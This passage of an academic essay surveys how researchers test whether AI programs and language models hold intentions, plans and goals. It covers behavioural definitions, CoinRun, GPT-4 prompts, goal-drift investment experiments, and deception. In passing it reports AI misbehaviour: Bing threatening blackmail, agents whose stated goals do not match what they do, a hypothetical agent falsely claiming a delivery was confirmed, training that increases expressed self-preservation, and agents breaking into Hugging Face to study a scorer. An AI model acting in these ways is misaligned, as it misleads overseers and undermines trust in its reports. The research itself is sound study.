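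Ward and colleagues' definition reverses both verdicts. The sleeping user would have left the app running whatever the program showed, so guaranteeing that outcome makes no alternative any better, and the program does not intend it. More generally, they prove that if an agent intentionally causes an outcome, its decision is an actual cause of that outcome in the agent's own model of the world. The program can, however, intend ordinary watching even though something better was possible.

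They also compare their definition with seven requirements that Hal Ashton set out in 2022 for a definition of intent that courts could apply to algorithms:

1. An agent can intend only results that it foresees its actions could cause.
2. The result doesn't have to be likely. Otherwise people could escape blame by attempting crimes that would probably fail.
3. What matters is what the agent itself takes to be foreseeable and to cause what.
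4. An agent can intend a result that it fails to achieve.
5. Whoever intends an end also intends the steps needed to reach it.
6. An agent can *indirectly* intend a side effect, as when someone bombs a plane to claim insurance on it and thereby kills the passengers.
7. An agent intends a result of its future actions only if it is committed to taking those actions.

Ward and colleagues claim to meet all of these except the sixth, which they leave out because they are defining direct intent. For the third, their example is Louis, who is driving to his uncle's house to kill him. He is so nervous that he runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. Louis doesn't know who the pedestrian is, so in his model of the world hitting the pedestrian doesn't cause his uncle's death, and he doesn't intend it.

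Ward and colleagues' claim to capture commitment is weaker. They argue that an agent's policy covers its future decisions as well as its present one. But the routing program that recomputes everything from scratch each second also has a policy, so an agent can intend an outcome in their sense without being committed to it in Bratman's.

### Reading an intention off what a program does

The first definition depends on the agent's utility and its model of the world, which are hard to find inside a modern program. Ward and colleagues therefore give a second definition that uses only behaviour. An investigator fixes an outcome in the program's actual surroundings and sees whether the program changes its policy. If it does, and no smaller intervention would have had the same effect, the program behaviourally intended the outcome.

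The firm could try this on the routing program that started sending van 12 past the hospital without leaving the driver time to stop. First, the engineers give the program data showing that a bicycle courier has already delivered the parcel. If the program still sends the van within fifty metres of the door, it wasn't trying to get the parcel delivered. On another day, they enter "delivered" in the firm's records while the parcel is still in the van. If the program then sends the van somewhere else, that is evidence that it was trying to get the entry into the records.

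The two definitions agree under two conditions. The program must be *robustly optimal*, meaning it gets the highest expected utility available however anyone changes the surroundings described in the model. It must also choose its usual policy over the alternative only when the usual policy is strictly better. Otherwise, it might keep its usual policy even when a guarantee has made the two equally good. For example, if sending the van cost nothing, the routing program might still send it after the courier had delivered the parcel.

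Robust optimality is a demanding requirement. The routing program may have no way of learning about couriers, in which case its failure to respond to one shows nothing about its aims. Or its training may have included thousands of deliveries but none that someone else had already completed, so it keeps sending vans because of something like habit, just as a person can drive halfway to work on a day off without intending to go there.

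### Older verdicts on CoinRun and GPT-4

Ward and colleagues applied the behavioural definition to some game-playing agents from 2022. In CoinRun, a player runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. In the ordinary version, the player starts at the left end of the level and the coin is always at the right end. Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on this version and then moved the coin. The agent ignored the coin and ran skilfully to the end of the level.

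Goal misgeneralisation occurs when a trained system competently pursues, in new settings, a goal other than the one it was trained for. In the standard example, an agent was trained on game levels that always had the coin at the end, so it would have earned the same reward whether it went for the coin or for the end of the level.

When Ward and colleagues put the coin directly in front of this agent, guaranteeing that the agent would get it, the agent still ran to the end of the level. They conclude that it hadn't intended to get the coin. Another agent, trained on levels with coins in many different places, no longer ran to the end when a coin was put right in front of it, so they conclude that it did intend to get the coin. They acknowledge that they couldn't check every combination of outcomes. Strictly, the first result shows only that the coin wasn't a sufficient reason for running to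 the end.

Ward and colleagues also tested GPT-4, a language model OpenAI released in 2023. They told it that a user thought he was having a heart attack and wanted to know whether to chew aspirin. GPT-4 told him to call for emergency help and not to treat himself. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, GPT-4 told him to chew the aspirin unless he was allergic. They take this as evidence that GPT-4 intended to get him medical help, since it changed its advice once help was certain.

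In another test, GPT-4 was instructed to make the user say "banana", and the user asked what to have for breakfast. GPT-4 hinted at a long yellow fruit. If the user suggested a banana, it agreed and stopped hinting, but if the user suggested an apple, it hinted next at a fruit that monkeys love. By this test, GPT-4 intended the user to say "banana" and not "apple". When it was also told that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey", GPT-4 first tried to get the user to say "monkey", and moved on to "banana" once that had worked.

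These demonstrations use a few prompts, and changing a prompt can do more than guarantee an outcome, as an example from Ward and colleagues shows. A user asked GPT-4 to translate French instructions for making C-4, an explosive, and it did. When the user repeated the request but added that he already knew how to make C-4, GPT-4 refused. Guaranteeing the user's knowledge had changed what GPT-4 did, so by the behavioural definition it had originally intended to teach him to make explosives.

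Ward and colleagues offer two interpretations. GPT-4 may not have recognised the instructions as a recipe for C-4 until the user named it, much as Louis didn't recognise his uncle. In that case the verdict is wrong. Or GPT-4 may have recognised them from the start, and naming the explosive made it give more weight to avoiding harm and less to being helpful. If so, they think GPT-4 may have intended the original translation to teach the user how to make C-4.

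A useful comparison would be a prompt in which the user names C-4 without claiming to know how to make it. If GPT-4 refused that request too, the name alone would be enough to explain the refusal, and we could not infer from the change in behaviour whether GPT-4 had wanted the user to know. The heart attack example needs the same care, because an ambulance on its way also makes it safer to discuss aspirin. Guaranteeing an outcome can reveal an intention only if it changes nothing else, which is hard to arrange when any word in the prompt can affect the response.

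### How hard a program tries

Other researchers have measured how strongly a program pursues a goal that someone has already chosen for it. Failing at a task isn't good evidence of lacking the goal, since a weak chess player may badly want to win. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, therefore compared what a model achieved with what it could have achieved by fully using its abilities:

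goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of abilities − random result).

A score of 1 means the model used its full ability, and a score of 0 means it did no better than chance. Suppose a model has to build the tallest tower it can from two of five blocks. Picking blocks at random gives an average of 15 centimetres. The model could average 17 given its skill at measuring, but its towers average 16.5. Its score is then (16.5 − 15) / (17 − 15), or 0.75.

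It is hard to find out what a model could do if it tried. Everitt and colleagues tested each model on parts of a task separately, such as estimating one block's height from unreliable measurements, and used the results to simulate how well it should do on the whole task. The tasks included building a tall tower, dividing blocks into two towers of nearly equal height, and building those towers while some actions went wrong at random and Wikipedia passages interrupted the work. They tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025.

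Most of the models fell short of full goal-directedness. Every model took fewer measurements of each block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably measure them again, and then built a poor tower without doing so. Goal-directedness scores also differed from task success. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were nearly perfect at building a specified tower, but did no better than the other models when they also had to plan what to build, so they received lower scores.

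The models ranked in roughly the same order on every task, and the order was mostly the same for how readily they rebuilt a tower that kept falling down. This suggests that the score measures something fairly stable about a model. Encouraging Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" helped somewhat, but it still performed below its ability.

A low score can still have several explanations. Everitt and colleagues measured how far the models pursued the goal in the prompt, but developers may also have trained the models to keep their answers short or finish quickly. A model that stopped measuring early might have been pursuing one of those other goals quite effectively. Similarly, the routing program that sends vans past the hospital would score badly at delivering parcels but very well at filling the firm's records. The models are also old now, and Everitt and colleagues left out models that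 reasoned at length before answering, because these often made up the environment's replies.

### A car, a pedestrian and a parked truck

Cano Córdoba (2025), in *Towards Responsible AI*, a doctoral thesis at Graz University of Technology, proposes a measure for programs that make a series of decisions. It is meant for investigations after something has gone wrong, such as a self-driving car hitting a pedestrian. For each moment before the collision, the method calculates three probabilities of a collision: the highest that any permitted driver could produce from there, the lowest, and the one that the actual driver produces. It then combines them into two numbers:

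agency = highest − lowest

intention quotient = (actual − lowest) / (highest − lowest).

Suppose the most dangerous driver would hit the pedestrian with a probability of 0.8, the most careful with a probability of 0.2 and the actual driver with a probability of 0.65. The agency is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, and the intention quotient is (0.65 − 0.2) / 0.6 = 0.75. If the road were so icy that every driver had nearly the same chance of a collision, the agency would be close to zero, and we could learn very little about this driver from the quotient.

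Cano Córdoba tried this on a simulated accident in which a truck hid the pedestrian and a puddle made the road slippery. The driver's quotient was 0.73, but the average agency was only 0.18, well below the 0.5 he required. So he repeated the analysis on variations of the scene, changing the puddle's size and slipperiness, whether the truck blocked the view, and how cautiously the pedestrian behaved. He compared three drivers he had programmed himself. The one that hit the pedestrian when it got the chance had a quotient of 0.86, the one that ignored the pedestrian had 0.53, and the careful one had 0.14.

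He had set the threshold for evidence of intention at 0.75 and for evidence against it at 0.25, so the method gave a clear result for the first and third drivers. It gave none for the second even after a hundred scenes, which seems right for a reckless driver. But he had designed the drivers to differ in this way, so the experiment shows that the method can work, but not how well it would work on a driver that nobody understood.

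Unlike Ward and colleagues' definition, the quotient also can't separate an aim from a foreseen side effect in the scene as it happened, because it depends only on how likely the driver makes the outcome. Strategic Bomber and Terror Bomber both make the children's deaths nearly certain, so both would score close to 1. Varying the scene might separate them, since Strategic Bomber would leave the school alone if it were across the city, but someone would have to think of that variation.

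False beliefs cause a different problem, which Cano Córdoba himself discusses. He imagines a car that is trying to obey speed limits but whose camera reads 30 as 80. It speeds up to 80 in every 30 zone, just as a car trying to break the limit there would. He accepts that his method would find evidence of intentional speeding, and replies that the two cars are functionally equivalent to other road users. That is a reasonable basis for taking the car off the road, but it is wrong as an account of what the car was trying to do. We know this only because he told us about the camera.

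### Scoring intention out of four

Chiappetta and Mahari (2026), in *Intentionality is a Design Decision*, would have evaluators score the whole pattern of a system's behaviour. They use "intentionality" for behaving like something with intentions, and not for the property of being about something. Their Functional Intentionality Test has five parts, each with a score from 0 to 4:

- **Purpose**, or keeping to a stable objective.
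- **Foresight**, or anticipating consequences.
- **Volition**, or starting things without a prompt.
- **Temporal commitment**, or persisting over time and through interruptions.
- **Coherence**, or fitting means to ends consistently.

The average puts the system in one of five levels, and systems at higher levels should get closer supervision. For example, they estimate that a program which drafts contracts, revises them unprompted and remembers its negotiating position would score about 3, which puts it in the second-highest level. They suggest its developers could then require a lawyer's approval for important clauses or limit what it remembers between drafts.

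Chiappetta and Mahari describe the test as an unvalidated proposal and warn that systems might feign intention during an evaluation. The average can also hide a very low score on one measure. A system that scored 0 on purpose and 4 on everything else would average 3.2 and reach the second-highest level, although it is hard to see what it could intend without an objective. This may not matter if the aim is to decide how closely to watch a system, since foresight and initiative could be dangerous in any combination. But it makes the score a poor guide to whether the system intends a particular outcome.

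### Which cheese does the mouse want?

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. They criticise, among others, a measure proposed by Matt MacDermott and colleagues. In the spirit of Dennett, it counts a system as goal-directed to the extent that we can predict its behaviour by supposing that it maximises some utility function. On this measure, a mouse that keeps heading for the cheese in a maze would score highly for the goal of getting cheese.

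Rajcic and Søgaard argue that a mouse's path through a maze to a piece of cheese doesn't show which goal it is pursuing. It might want that piece of cheese, any cheese, the protein in the cheese or an end to its hunger, and all of these goals predict the same path. Inferring goals is harder when there are other mice. If one mouse sees another walk away from the cheese, the other may be bluffing or may have a poor sense of smell, and what the first mouse should conclude depends on what it thinks the other expects it to do. Rajcic and Søgaard show that such calculations quickly become too large to carry out. They conclude that a measure of goal-directedness measures how well someone's formal model fits the system.

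Experiments can settle some of these questions. If we replace the cheese with nuts and the mouse eats them just as eagerly, it probably wasn't after cheese. We can never test every possible description of the goal, but the same is true of people. The driver of van 12 may intend to deliver this parcel, or whatever parcel is on his list, and he may never have thought about the difference. So behaviour leaves some vagueness in what an agent intends, but it doesn't follow that there is no fact about whether the agent intends anything. As with the recommender, a verdict can depend on the investigator's model and still be correct or incorrect once the model is fixed.

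A more recent experiment shows that even simple behaviour can be puzzling. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), Arghal, Chen and colleagues had the language model GPT-OSS-20B move through small mazes drawn in text. When a locked door stood in the way, the model fetched the key and reached its goal every time. When they removed the door but left the now useless key, the model still picked it up in 17 per cent of runs. Three quarters of its mistaken moves in those mazes were towards the key.

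The model may sometimes have intended to get the key. Arghal and colleagues suggest that it had learned to associate keys with progress in games, and that this interfered with the goal in the prompt. The association might have briefly given the model the aim of getting the key, or it might have diverted the model without any such aim, as a person might reach for a light switch out of habit during a power cut. The percentages don't show which happened.

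### The thermostat passes

A thermostat also meets the behavioural definition. It leaves the heating off if the afternoon sun is sure to keep the room warm, so its behaviour changes when the outcome is guaranteed. The light switch doesn't meet the definition, because it stays where it is even if another circuit lights the lamp. Ward and colleagues acknowledge that, under their definition, anything that adapts may count as having intentions, which includes a very broad range of systems. Critics can argue that if a thermostat passes the test, the test must be detecting something other than intention.

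Ward and colleagues reply that the definition is more appropriate the better we can describe a system as a rational agent that maximises its utility. This reply helps because robust optimality requires a system to cope with every change in the model, and a thermostat cannot. Suppose someone swaps two wires so that the signal for heat turns on the air conditioning. As the room gets colder, the thermostat signals for more heat, which cools the room further. A person would soon notice and turn the dial the other way. The thermostat therefore falls far short of the condition that would make its behaviour a reliable guide to intention. GPT-4 came closer, since it could adapt to a wide range of tasks, though Ward and colleagues say only that it is arguably close enough for their result to apply approximately.

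On this reply, intention comes in degrees, and a system has more of it when it can adapt to a wider range of changes while pursuing the same outcome. McCarthy, who ascribed beliefs to thermostats, would have accepted this. But a degree of evidence is easy to confuse with a degree of intention. A jury may be sixty per cent sure that a driver meant to hit someone without thinking that he only partly intended it. Cano Córdoba is careful to call his numbers evidence. If intending requires being set on an outcome, as Bratman thinks, it isn't obvious how a program could be set on a delivery to degree 0.6, though it could be more or less persistent in pursuing it.

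### What would persuade whom

Someone who shares Dennett's later view can accept behaviour as the decisive evidence, as long as there is enough of it. If the program responded sensibly to many different guarantees, including ones its designers never tried, they would have no reason to withhold the word "intends". Someone who considers all talk of intentions a useful fiction can use the same experiments to find out when the fiction is worth using, but no result would persuade them that it was true.

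People who think programs only borrow intentions will say that these tests can show which outcome a program pursues but not whose aim it is. Even if the program responded perfectly, they would still look for whatever they think makes an aim its own, such as a history of learning or a first-person perspective.

People who think that unplanned behaviour reveals a program's own intentions benefit most from these tests, but they also need to know what the designers wanted. In CoinRun, the designers wanted the agent to get the coin, but the agent behaved the same way when the coin was guaranteed. This still doesn't establish that the agent intended to reach the end of the level, which someone could test by starting it there and seeing whether it stayed.

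Intentions also require something inside the program that represents the outcome, and behaviour provides only indirect evidence of this. For this reason, Arghal and colleagues argue that behaviour isn't enough. They decoded a rough map of the maze from their model's internal states and found that many of its wrong moves would have been right on that map. A model that walks away from its goal may be pursuing something else or may have put the goal in the wrong place on its map, and its steps would be the same in either case.

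## Whether language models hold plans and keep to them

An engineer can look at the routing program's stack to see which goals it is pursuing, but a language model has no such list. It takes in text, calculates how likely each possible next word or part of a word is, and picks one. Software adds that piece to the text and runs the model again. When a user returns to a conversation, an ordinary model has only the text so far to work from, so any plan it holds must be in that text or in the activity inside the model as it processes the text. Language agents can also keep plans in files, which programmers set up for the model to read and add to.

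### A Valentine's party in Smallville

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *AI Wellbeing*, argue that some language agents already have beliefs and desires on most leading theories of what those are. Their main example is a group of agents that Park and colleagues built in 2023 to live in a simulated town called Smallville. Each agent starts with a written backstory that gives its job, relationships and goals. It then gets through the day like this:

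1. The program describes the agent's surroundings in English and stores the descriptions in a long file called a memory stream.
2. The language model rates the memories for importance and picks out those that matter now.
3. The model draws general conclusions from them, for example about the agent's relationships.
4. The model writes a detailed plan for the day, which also goes into the memory stream, and can revise it when something happens.

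One agent's backstory included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. The agent met every resident of the town, invited them, asked what they would like to do there and used their answers in its planning.

On one popular theory, to want something is to be disposed to act in ways that would bring it about if one's beliefs were true, and the agent acts in such ways. On Dennett's theory, it is enough that the goal of holding a party makes sense of many conversations that otherwise have little in common. The philosopher Jerry Fodor had a stricter view, on which beliefs and desires are states inside a thing that have contents the world can match or fail to match, and that cause behaviour roughly as common sense expects. The sentences in the agent's memory stream seem to meet these conditions too. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini conclude that these agents have a language of thought, which is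 English.

They accept that some theories give a different answer. A few philosophers tie desire to conscious pleasure, and others define belief by the detailed workings of human psychology, which the agents don't share. Searle would object that the English sentences in the file mean something only to the people who read them.

Most of this argument concerns belief and desire, and intending takes more than wanting. The agent's daily plan is a better candidate for an intention. It clearly plays one of Bratman's three roles for intentions, since the plan for a party led the agent to work out whom to invite and what to do there. It also guides re-planning to some extent. It is less clear whether the plan would lead the agent to decline a conflicting option, such as a neighbour's offer of dinner at the hour of the party, because that depends on how the model uses the plan.

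Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini consider the objection that the same reasoning gives desires to characters in novels. They imagine an author who gives each character beliefs and desires and then works out, step by step, what each would do. They reply that these characters are like marionettes. Each of a marionette's movements is explained partly by the puppeteer's thoughts about that very movement, so the marionette has no mental states of its own, and the same is true of the characters. The agent is different because people wrote the party into its backstory without ever thinking about its conversation with a particular resident.

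This answer counts against the view that programs only borrow intentions, because it makes the source of the goal less important than the source of each action. But it can't be a complete answer, because nobody thinks about each thing a thermostat does either. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini also doubt that a language model without the surrounding files has desires stable enough to make it an agent.

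### List's two conditions

The philosopher Christian List agrees with Dennett that we should ask whether a system is best explained as an agent, but he treats the answer as evidence of whether it is an agent rather than as what makes it an agent. *Can AI systems have free will?* (List, 2025) argues that if we can't explain a program well without attributing beliefs and goals to it, we have good reason to think that it is an *intentional agent*, which acts towards goals on the basis of such states. Similarly, physicists explain many things by assuming that gravity exists, which is a good reason to think that it does.

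He adds a test for whether such a state controls what the agent does. His example is raising an arm to vote "yes" in a committee. The intention to vote "yes" makes the difference if two things are true:

1. Without the intention, he wouldn't raise his arm.
2. With the intention, he would also raise it in other, similar circumstances.

A particular pattern of firing neurons usually fails this test because it is too specific. A person who raises his arm could have had the same intention with slightly different neural activity, and his arm would still have gone up. List thinks an AI system's goals could likewise explain its actions better than any description of its calculations. He excludes chess computers and thermostats because we can explain them at least as simply without mentioning choice.

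Many AI systems act only when someone prompts them. List compares such a system to a hibernating animal, whose agency is dormant for part of the time, so the agency may still belong to the system rather than to the people who prompt it. He doesn't claim that any current system has free will, and he agrees with Levinstein and Herrmann that whether language models have stable beliefs is largely an empirical matter.

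His first condition is easy to apply to Smallville. If someone deleted the party from the agent's files before the first morning, the invitations would presumably stop. The second condition is harder to apply, because it requires the goal to have the same effect when the surroundings change a little. A model can respond very differently to small changes in the text it is given, so some philosophers doubt that it has any goals.

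### Playing someone who intends

Language models learn from novels, screenplays, biographies and interviews, which are full of people with aims. If the text so far describes a helpful assistant, the most likely continuation is something such an assistant would write. In *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) therefore suggest thinking of a chatbot as playing a part. The character may have intentions, as Hamlet does, but on their account neither the chatbot nor the model behind it literally has any.

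A user can also lead the model into a different role, deliberately or not. In February 2023, users reported that Microsoft's Bing chatbot had threatened blackmail and declared its love. Shanahan and colleagues think that in such episodes the model has taken up another familiar character, such as the rejected lover, and they deny that this reveals what the model really wants. They compare the model to an improviser rather than an actor with a script, because it doesn't settle on one character in advance. Many characters fit what it has written so far, and each new sentence rules some out.

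The game of twenty questions can show that a chatbot has not settled on an object, even when it says it has. A user asks the chatbot to think of an object without naming it, asks some questions and then gives up. The chatbot says it was thinking of, for example, a violin. If the user regenerates that answer, the chatbot may name a guitar instead, which also fits all its earlier answers. If it had chosen the violin at the start, it would name the violin every time.

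The test works because a model given the same text repeats the same internal calculations, and chance enters only when the software picks a word. A choice the model had made early in the game would therefore still be there when it answered again. One could test a language agent in the same way by asking it to choose privately between two equally good river crossings for van 12, then regenerating its answer a hundred times. If it names the tunnel in half the answers and the ferry in the rest, it had not chosen either.

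Shanahan and colleagues point out in a footnote that designers can easily make a chatbot pass by letting it write the object in a hidden note. Language agents already keep such notes. But someone who favours the role-play account can say that the note is only a prop for the character, so separating the two views takes a different test. Suppose an agent playing a conscientious dispatcher has a note about the hospital delivery. A tester could have it play a bored dispatcher on her last day instead, keeping the note and everything else that matters to the delivery the same. The aim doesn't depend on the character if the parcel still gets priority whatever part the agent plays. But if the agent starts to accept airport collections that would make the parcel late, the aim belonged to the conscientious dispatcher.

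Shanahan and colleagues wrote mainly about *base models*, which have learned only to predict text. Developers usually train a model further before they release it, and Shanahan and colleagues say it is unclear how far their role-play account holds after that, though they still recommend it. They also admit that the difference between acting for oneself and playing someone who does so starts to look moot once a chatbot can send emails or spend money. An actor who plays a waiter in a working restaurant and brings people their food really does intend to bring it. A supporter of the role-play account will answer that this is because there is a person behind the part, and that a language model has no person behind its character. Someone with a functional account doesn't need there to be a person, as long as the character's plan functions as an intention.

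### A rhyme chosen in advance

Researchers can also look for plans inside the model. A poet who has just ended a line with "light" may decide to end the next one with "night" before working out the words that lead to it. A language model could instead write the second line word by word and select a rhyme only at the end.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, looked for planning in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model made by their employer, the AI company Anthropic. They broke the model's internal activity down into *features*, patterns that correspond to something recognisable, such as a particular word. At the line break in a couplet, before the model had written any of the second line, they found features for the word that would end it. Suppressing those features and activating the ones for a different word changed the line's ending, while the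 same intervention at other points in the text had no effect.

Changing the planned word in the experiment changed what the model wrote, so the word made a difference by List's first condition. The planned word also does a small version of one of Bratman's jobs, since the model has to find words that lead up to it. *(How) Do LLMs Plan in One Forward Pass?* gives a simpler example. Some models have features for a word such as "accountant" that make them write "an" instead of "a" before it, and suppressing these features changes what they write.

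Planning a rhyme still falls well short of commitment, because the model has to keep to the plan for only a few words and nothing in the poem makes the plan harder to carry out. A researcher could look for something like commitment by inserting an awkward word halfway through the second line, so that the obvious route to "night" no longer made sense. The model might find another way to end on "night", choose a new rhyme or finish without one. The first response would resemble what the routing program does when the bridge closes.

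It is also uncertain how many models plan even this far ahead. *What's the plan?* (2026) treats the work on Claude 3.5 Haiku as qualitative and applies a simpler method to 23 other models. Its data include 1,050 lines of verse and 500 questions whose answers are nouns such as "elephant". The researchers calculated the average difference in a model's internal activity between, for example, one rhyme and another, then added that difference to the model's activity as it ran. This changed the rhymes and answers in models of every size they tried, and also the words leading up to them.

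Ma and Rui, in *Where's the Plan?*, found weaker evidence of planning. In three families of models, they could read information about the coming rhyme from internal activity at the line break, more easily in larger models. But when they swapped this activity between runs to test whether the models used the information, only Gemma-3-27B relied on it. The two results may be compatible, because adding a strong signal shows only that a model can follow a rhyme it is given, not that it ordinarily chooses rhymes that way. *(How) Do LLMs Plan in One Forward Pass?* also reports that, on couplets, models often identify a rhyme ahead of time but even large ones seldom plan far ahead.

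In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which identifies the internal contents that a model is ready to put into words at a given moment. They call these contents the J-space. A model can hold an idea there and use it for the intermediate steps of silent reasoning. In Anthropic's example, the model can use "France" to find a capital, a currency or a continent. When researchers prevented Claude from using its J-space, it still chatted normally but lost its more demanding abilities.

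The J-space finding adds to the rhyme experiment by suggesting how a goal could be available for many purposes. An intention needs to be available in this way, for example to find means and reject conflicting options. But a model can hold the concept of France in its J-space without being committed to any goal. The finding therefore makes unstated plans more plausible but does not show that a model commits to one. To show commitment, researchers would need to find a goal in the J-space and show that the model keeps to it when a better option appears.

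### Profits or emissions

In 2025, Arike, Donoway and colleagues, in *Technical Report*, tested whether language agents keep to a goal over a long task. They put each agent in charge of a simulated investment fund and gave it a goal, such as minimising the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. News articles and emails then pushed it towards a competing goal, such as making money, without directly telling it to change. A stakeholder might write that pensioners needed higher returns.

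The researchers measured *goal drift* by comparing the agent's investments under pressure with those it made without pressure. If it put 80 per cent of its available money into suitable companies without pressure and 60 per cent under pressure, its drift was 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, and ran each experiment twenty times.

When the prompt only stated the goal, all four models drifted. Their scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 when the goal was profit and from 0.25 to 0.37 when it was low emissions. Much of the drift disappeared when the researchers added that this was the agent's "one and only goal". However, an agent under pressure can keep buying the right shares by copying what it did last time, without being committed to a goal.

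A second experiment made copying a bad strategy. The researchers told the agent that its real goal was to cut emissions, but that it should first pursue profit as a means to that end. Once the fund met a condition, such as reaching a given size, the agent had to notice and switch to buying low-emission companies and selling the others. This is closer to what Bratman has in mind, because the agent must treat one goal as a means to another and drop the means when it has served its purpose.

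GPT-4o mini drifted substantially from its original goal after pursuing profit for just 16 rounds of trading. Claude 3.5 Sonnet returned to investing in low-emission companies even after 64 rounds, which filled more than 90,000 tokens (words or parts of words). Its drift score for new investments was zero in all 240 such runs, although under the hardest conditions it kept a few shares that it should have sold. The agents were generally worse at selling shares they should not have kept than at buying the right ones.

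Arike and colleagues then tested why agents drifted. When they replaced the profit-seeking rounds with an equally long message that repeated a single token, most of the drift disappeared, so distance from the original instructions was probably not the main cause. When they replaced the agent's earlier replies with nonsense, it drifted more as the amount of nonsense grew. They propose that agents copy patterns in their own earlier text, but call the evidence only suggestive because most of the correlations were not statistically significant.

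### Taking over from a weaker agent

By 2026, the original test had become too easy. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated it with seven newer models or model versions and found almost no drift in 30 rounds of pressure. They then had the newer models take over a fund that GPT-4o mini had been running badly. The prompt still gave profit as the goal, but the record contained 30 rounds in which GPT-4o mini had drifted towards low emissions.

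Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash kept drifting. Versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 that reason at length before answering usually seemed to identify the right goal but struggled to pursue it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini reliably returned to making a profit.

These results are evidence against the weaker models meeting List's second condition. The goal in the prompt was the same, but it no longer had the same effect once someone else's mistakes came before it. A dispatcher who really intended to get the parcels to the hospital would hardly ignore it all afternoon because the colleague she took over from had ignored it all morning, though she might wonder whether the instructions had changed. Something similar may explain part of the drift, since GPT-5 mini kept to the goal much better when the prompt said explicitly that it should also use money tied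 up in existing shares.

The effect also depends on the task. In a simulated emergency department, where the agents had to put insured patients first, nearly all the models recovered after taking over from an agent that had drifted under pressure. These findings cover models from 2024 and 2025. The most reliable of them, GPT-5.1, may be a better guide to later models than the average is.

Even if a model pursued a goal with perfect persistence, it would be unclear whose goal it was, because the software gives the model the original instructions again each time it produces a word. The model is like a driver whose dispatcher sits beside him and repeats the hospital's address all the way there. If the driver arrives, the reason may be the dispatcher's persistence rather than his own. Freire and colleagues propose the term *agentic tool* for a system that pursues goals with some independence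 while its objectives depend on human design and use. An agent that only follows a standing prompt fits this description well.

Menon and colleagues came close to testing this. After an agent had pursued profit for 15 rounds, they rewrote its original instructions without telling it, making low emissions the goal. The GPT and Gemini models switched to the new goal at once. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit, although the version of Sonnet that reasons at length usually switched.

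The agents that carried on could still read 15 rounds of their own profit-seeking and may simply have copied it, so their persistence doesn't show that they had made the goal their own. An agent that switched at once may still have had an intention, since an open-minded agent, in Rao and Georgeff's sense, would drop a goal when its desires changed. A better test would remove the goal from both the instructions and the record, leaving only the agent's own plan for reaching it. If the agent then worked out new steps when the plan failed, its persistence would no longer come from the user's repetition. Arike and colleagues studied only goals that came from prompts, and recommend looking next at goals that a model may have acquired in training. The agents that broke into Hugging Face are a more promising case here, because nobody had asked them to study the scorer.

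### Asking the model

A much simpler method is to ask a model what it is trying to do. Arike and colleagues did this at the end of their hardest experiment and had another language model classify the answers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had hardly drifted from its goal, never gave the wrong goal, while GPT-4o mini, which had drifted most, gave a wrong one in a large majority of runs. The answers were therefore informative about what the agents had been doing.

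The agents may not have drawn on any special knowledge of their aims, though. Each agent could read the record of its trades, and anyone who read the same record could have guessed that the agent was seeking profit. An agent that works out its goal from its past trades knows that goal only as an onlooker would, and lacks the knowledge without observation that Anscombe described. Researchers could test this by giving the record to a second model and seeing whether it guesses the goal equally well.

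In the game of twenty questions, the chatbot's false report that it had a violin in mind is convincing because a violin fits all its earlier answers. A model could likewise make up a reason for sending van 12 through the tunnel, and the reason would sound plausible whether or not it had played any part in the choice.

Training also makes a model's statements about its aims harder to interpret. People often say they want to go on living, so a model trained on their writing will tend to say so too. Developers then train it further on which answers people prefer. Shanahan and colleagues cite experiments by Perez and colleagues in which some training of this kind made models more likely to express a desire for self-preservation. Developers can also train a model to deny having any desires. Either kind of training could change what the model says about its aims without making the same change to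 what it pursues.

An agent's reports can also differ from its behaviour within a single task. In Menon and colleagues' experiments, agents often wrote messages that suggested they were following the right goal while their investments drifted somewhat from it. That needn't be dishonest, since people also announce plans that they fail to carry out. But it means that an agent's correct statement of its goal is poor evidence that it is acting on that goal.

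When Anthropic announced the rhyme research, it argued that there are limits to what people can learn by talking to a model, and pointed out that people don't know all the details of how their own brains work either. The later research on the J-space suggests that some of a model's reports may still be accurate, because a model can report at least some of the contents it uses in reasoning. A researcher could test a report by replacing one goal with another inside the model, leaving the text unchanged, and then asking the model what it was trying to do. If its answer and its behaviour both changed to match the new goal, the researcher would have much better reason to believe the answer.

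## When the answer matters for deception, blame and the law

Suppose an agent writes to a dispatcher, "I have confirmed the delivery with the ward", but it never contacted the ward. It might have lost track of what it had done, written what usually comes at the end of a finished job, or wanted the dispatcher to stop asking. In the first two cases the program is unreliable, but in the third most people would say that it deceived the dispatcher.

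An intention separates the third case from the others. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, report broad agreement that a deceiver intends to make someone believe something the deceiver thinks is false. A designer of cooperating programs can set intention aside because the design is the same whether or not the programs have intentions. But anyone who wants to know whether the agent deceived the dispatcher must either find out what it intended or define deception differently.

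### Two ways around the word

Carroll and colleagues treat deception as a special case of manipulation. Under their definition, which Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023) quote in *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, a system is manipulative if it acts "as if it were pursuing an incentive" to change someone intentionally and covertly. In their sense, a system has an incentive to do something if doing it increases the reward the system receives in training. For example, a program that recommends videos may have an incentive to make its users' tastes more predictable.

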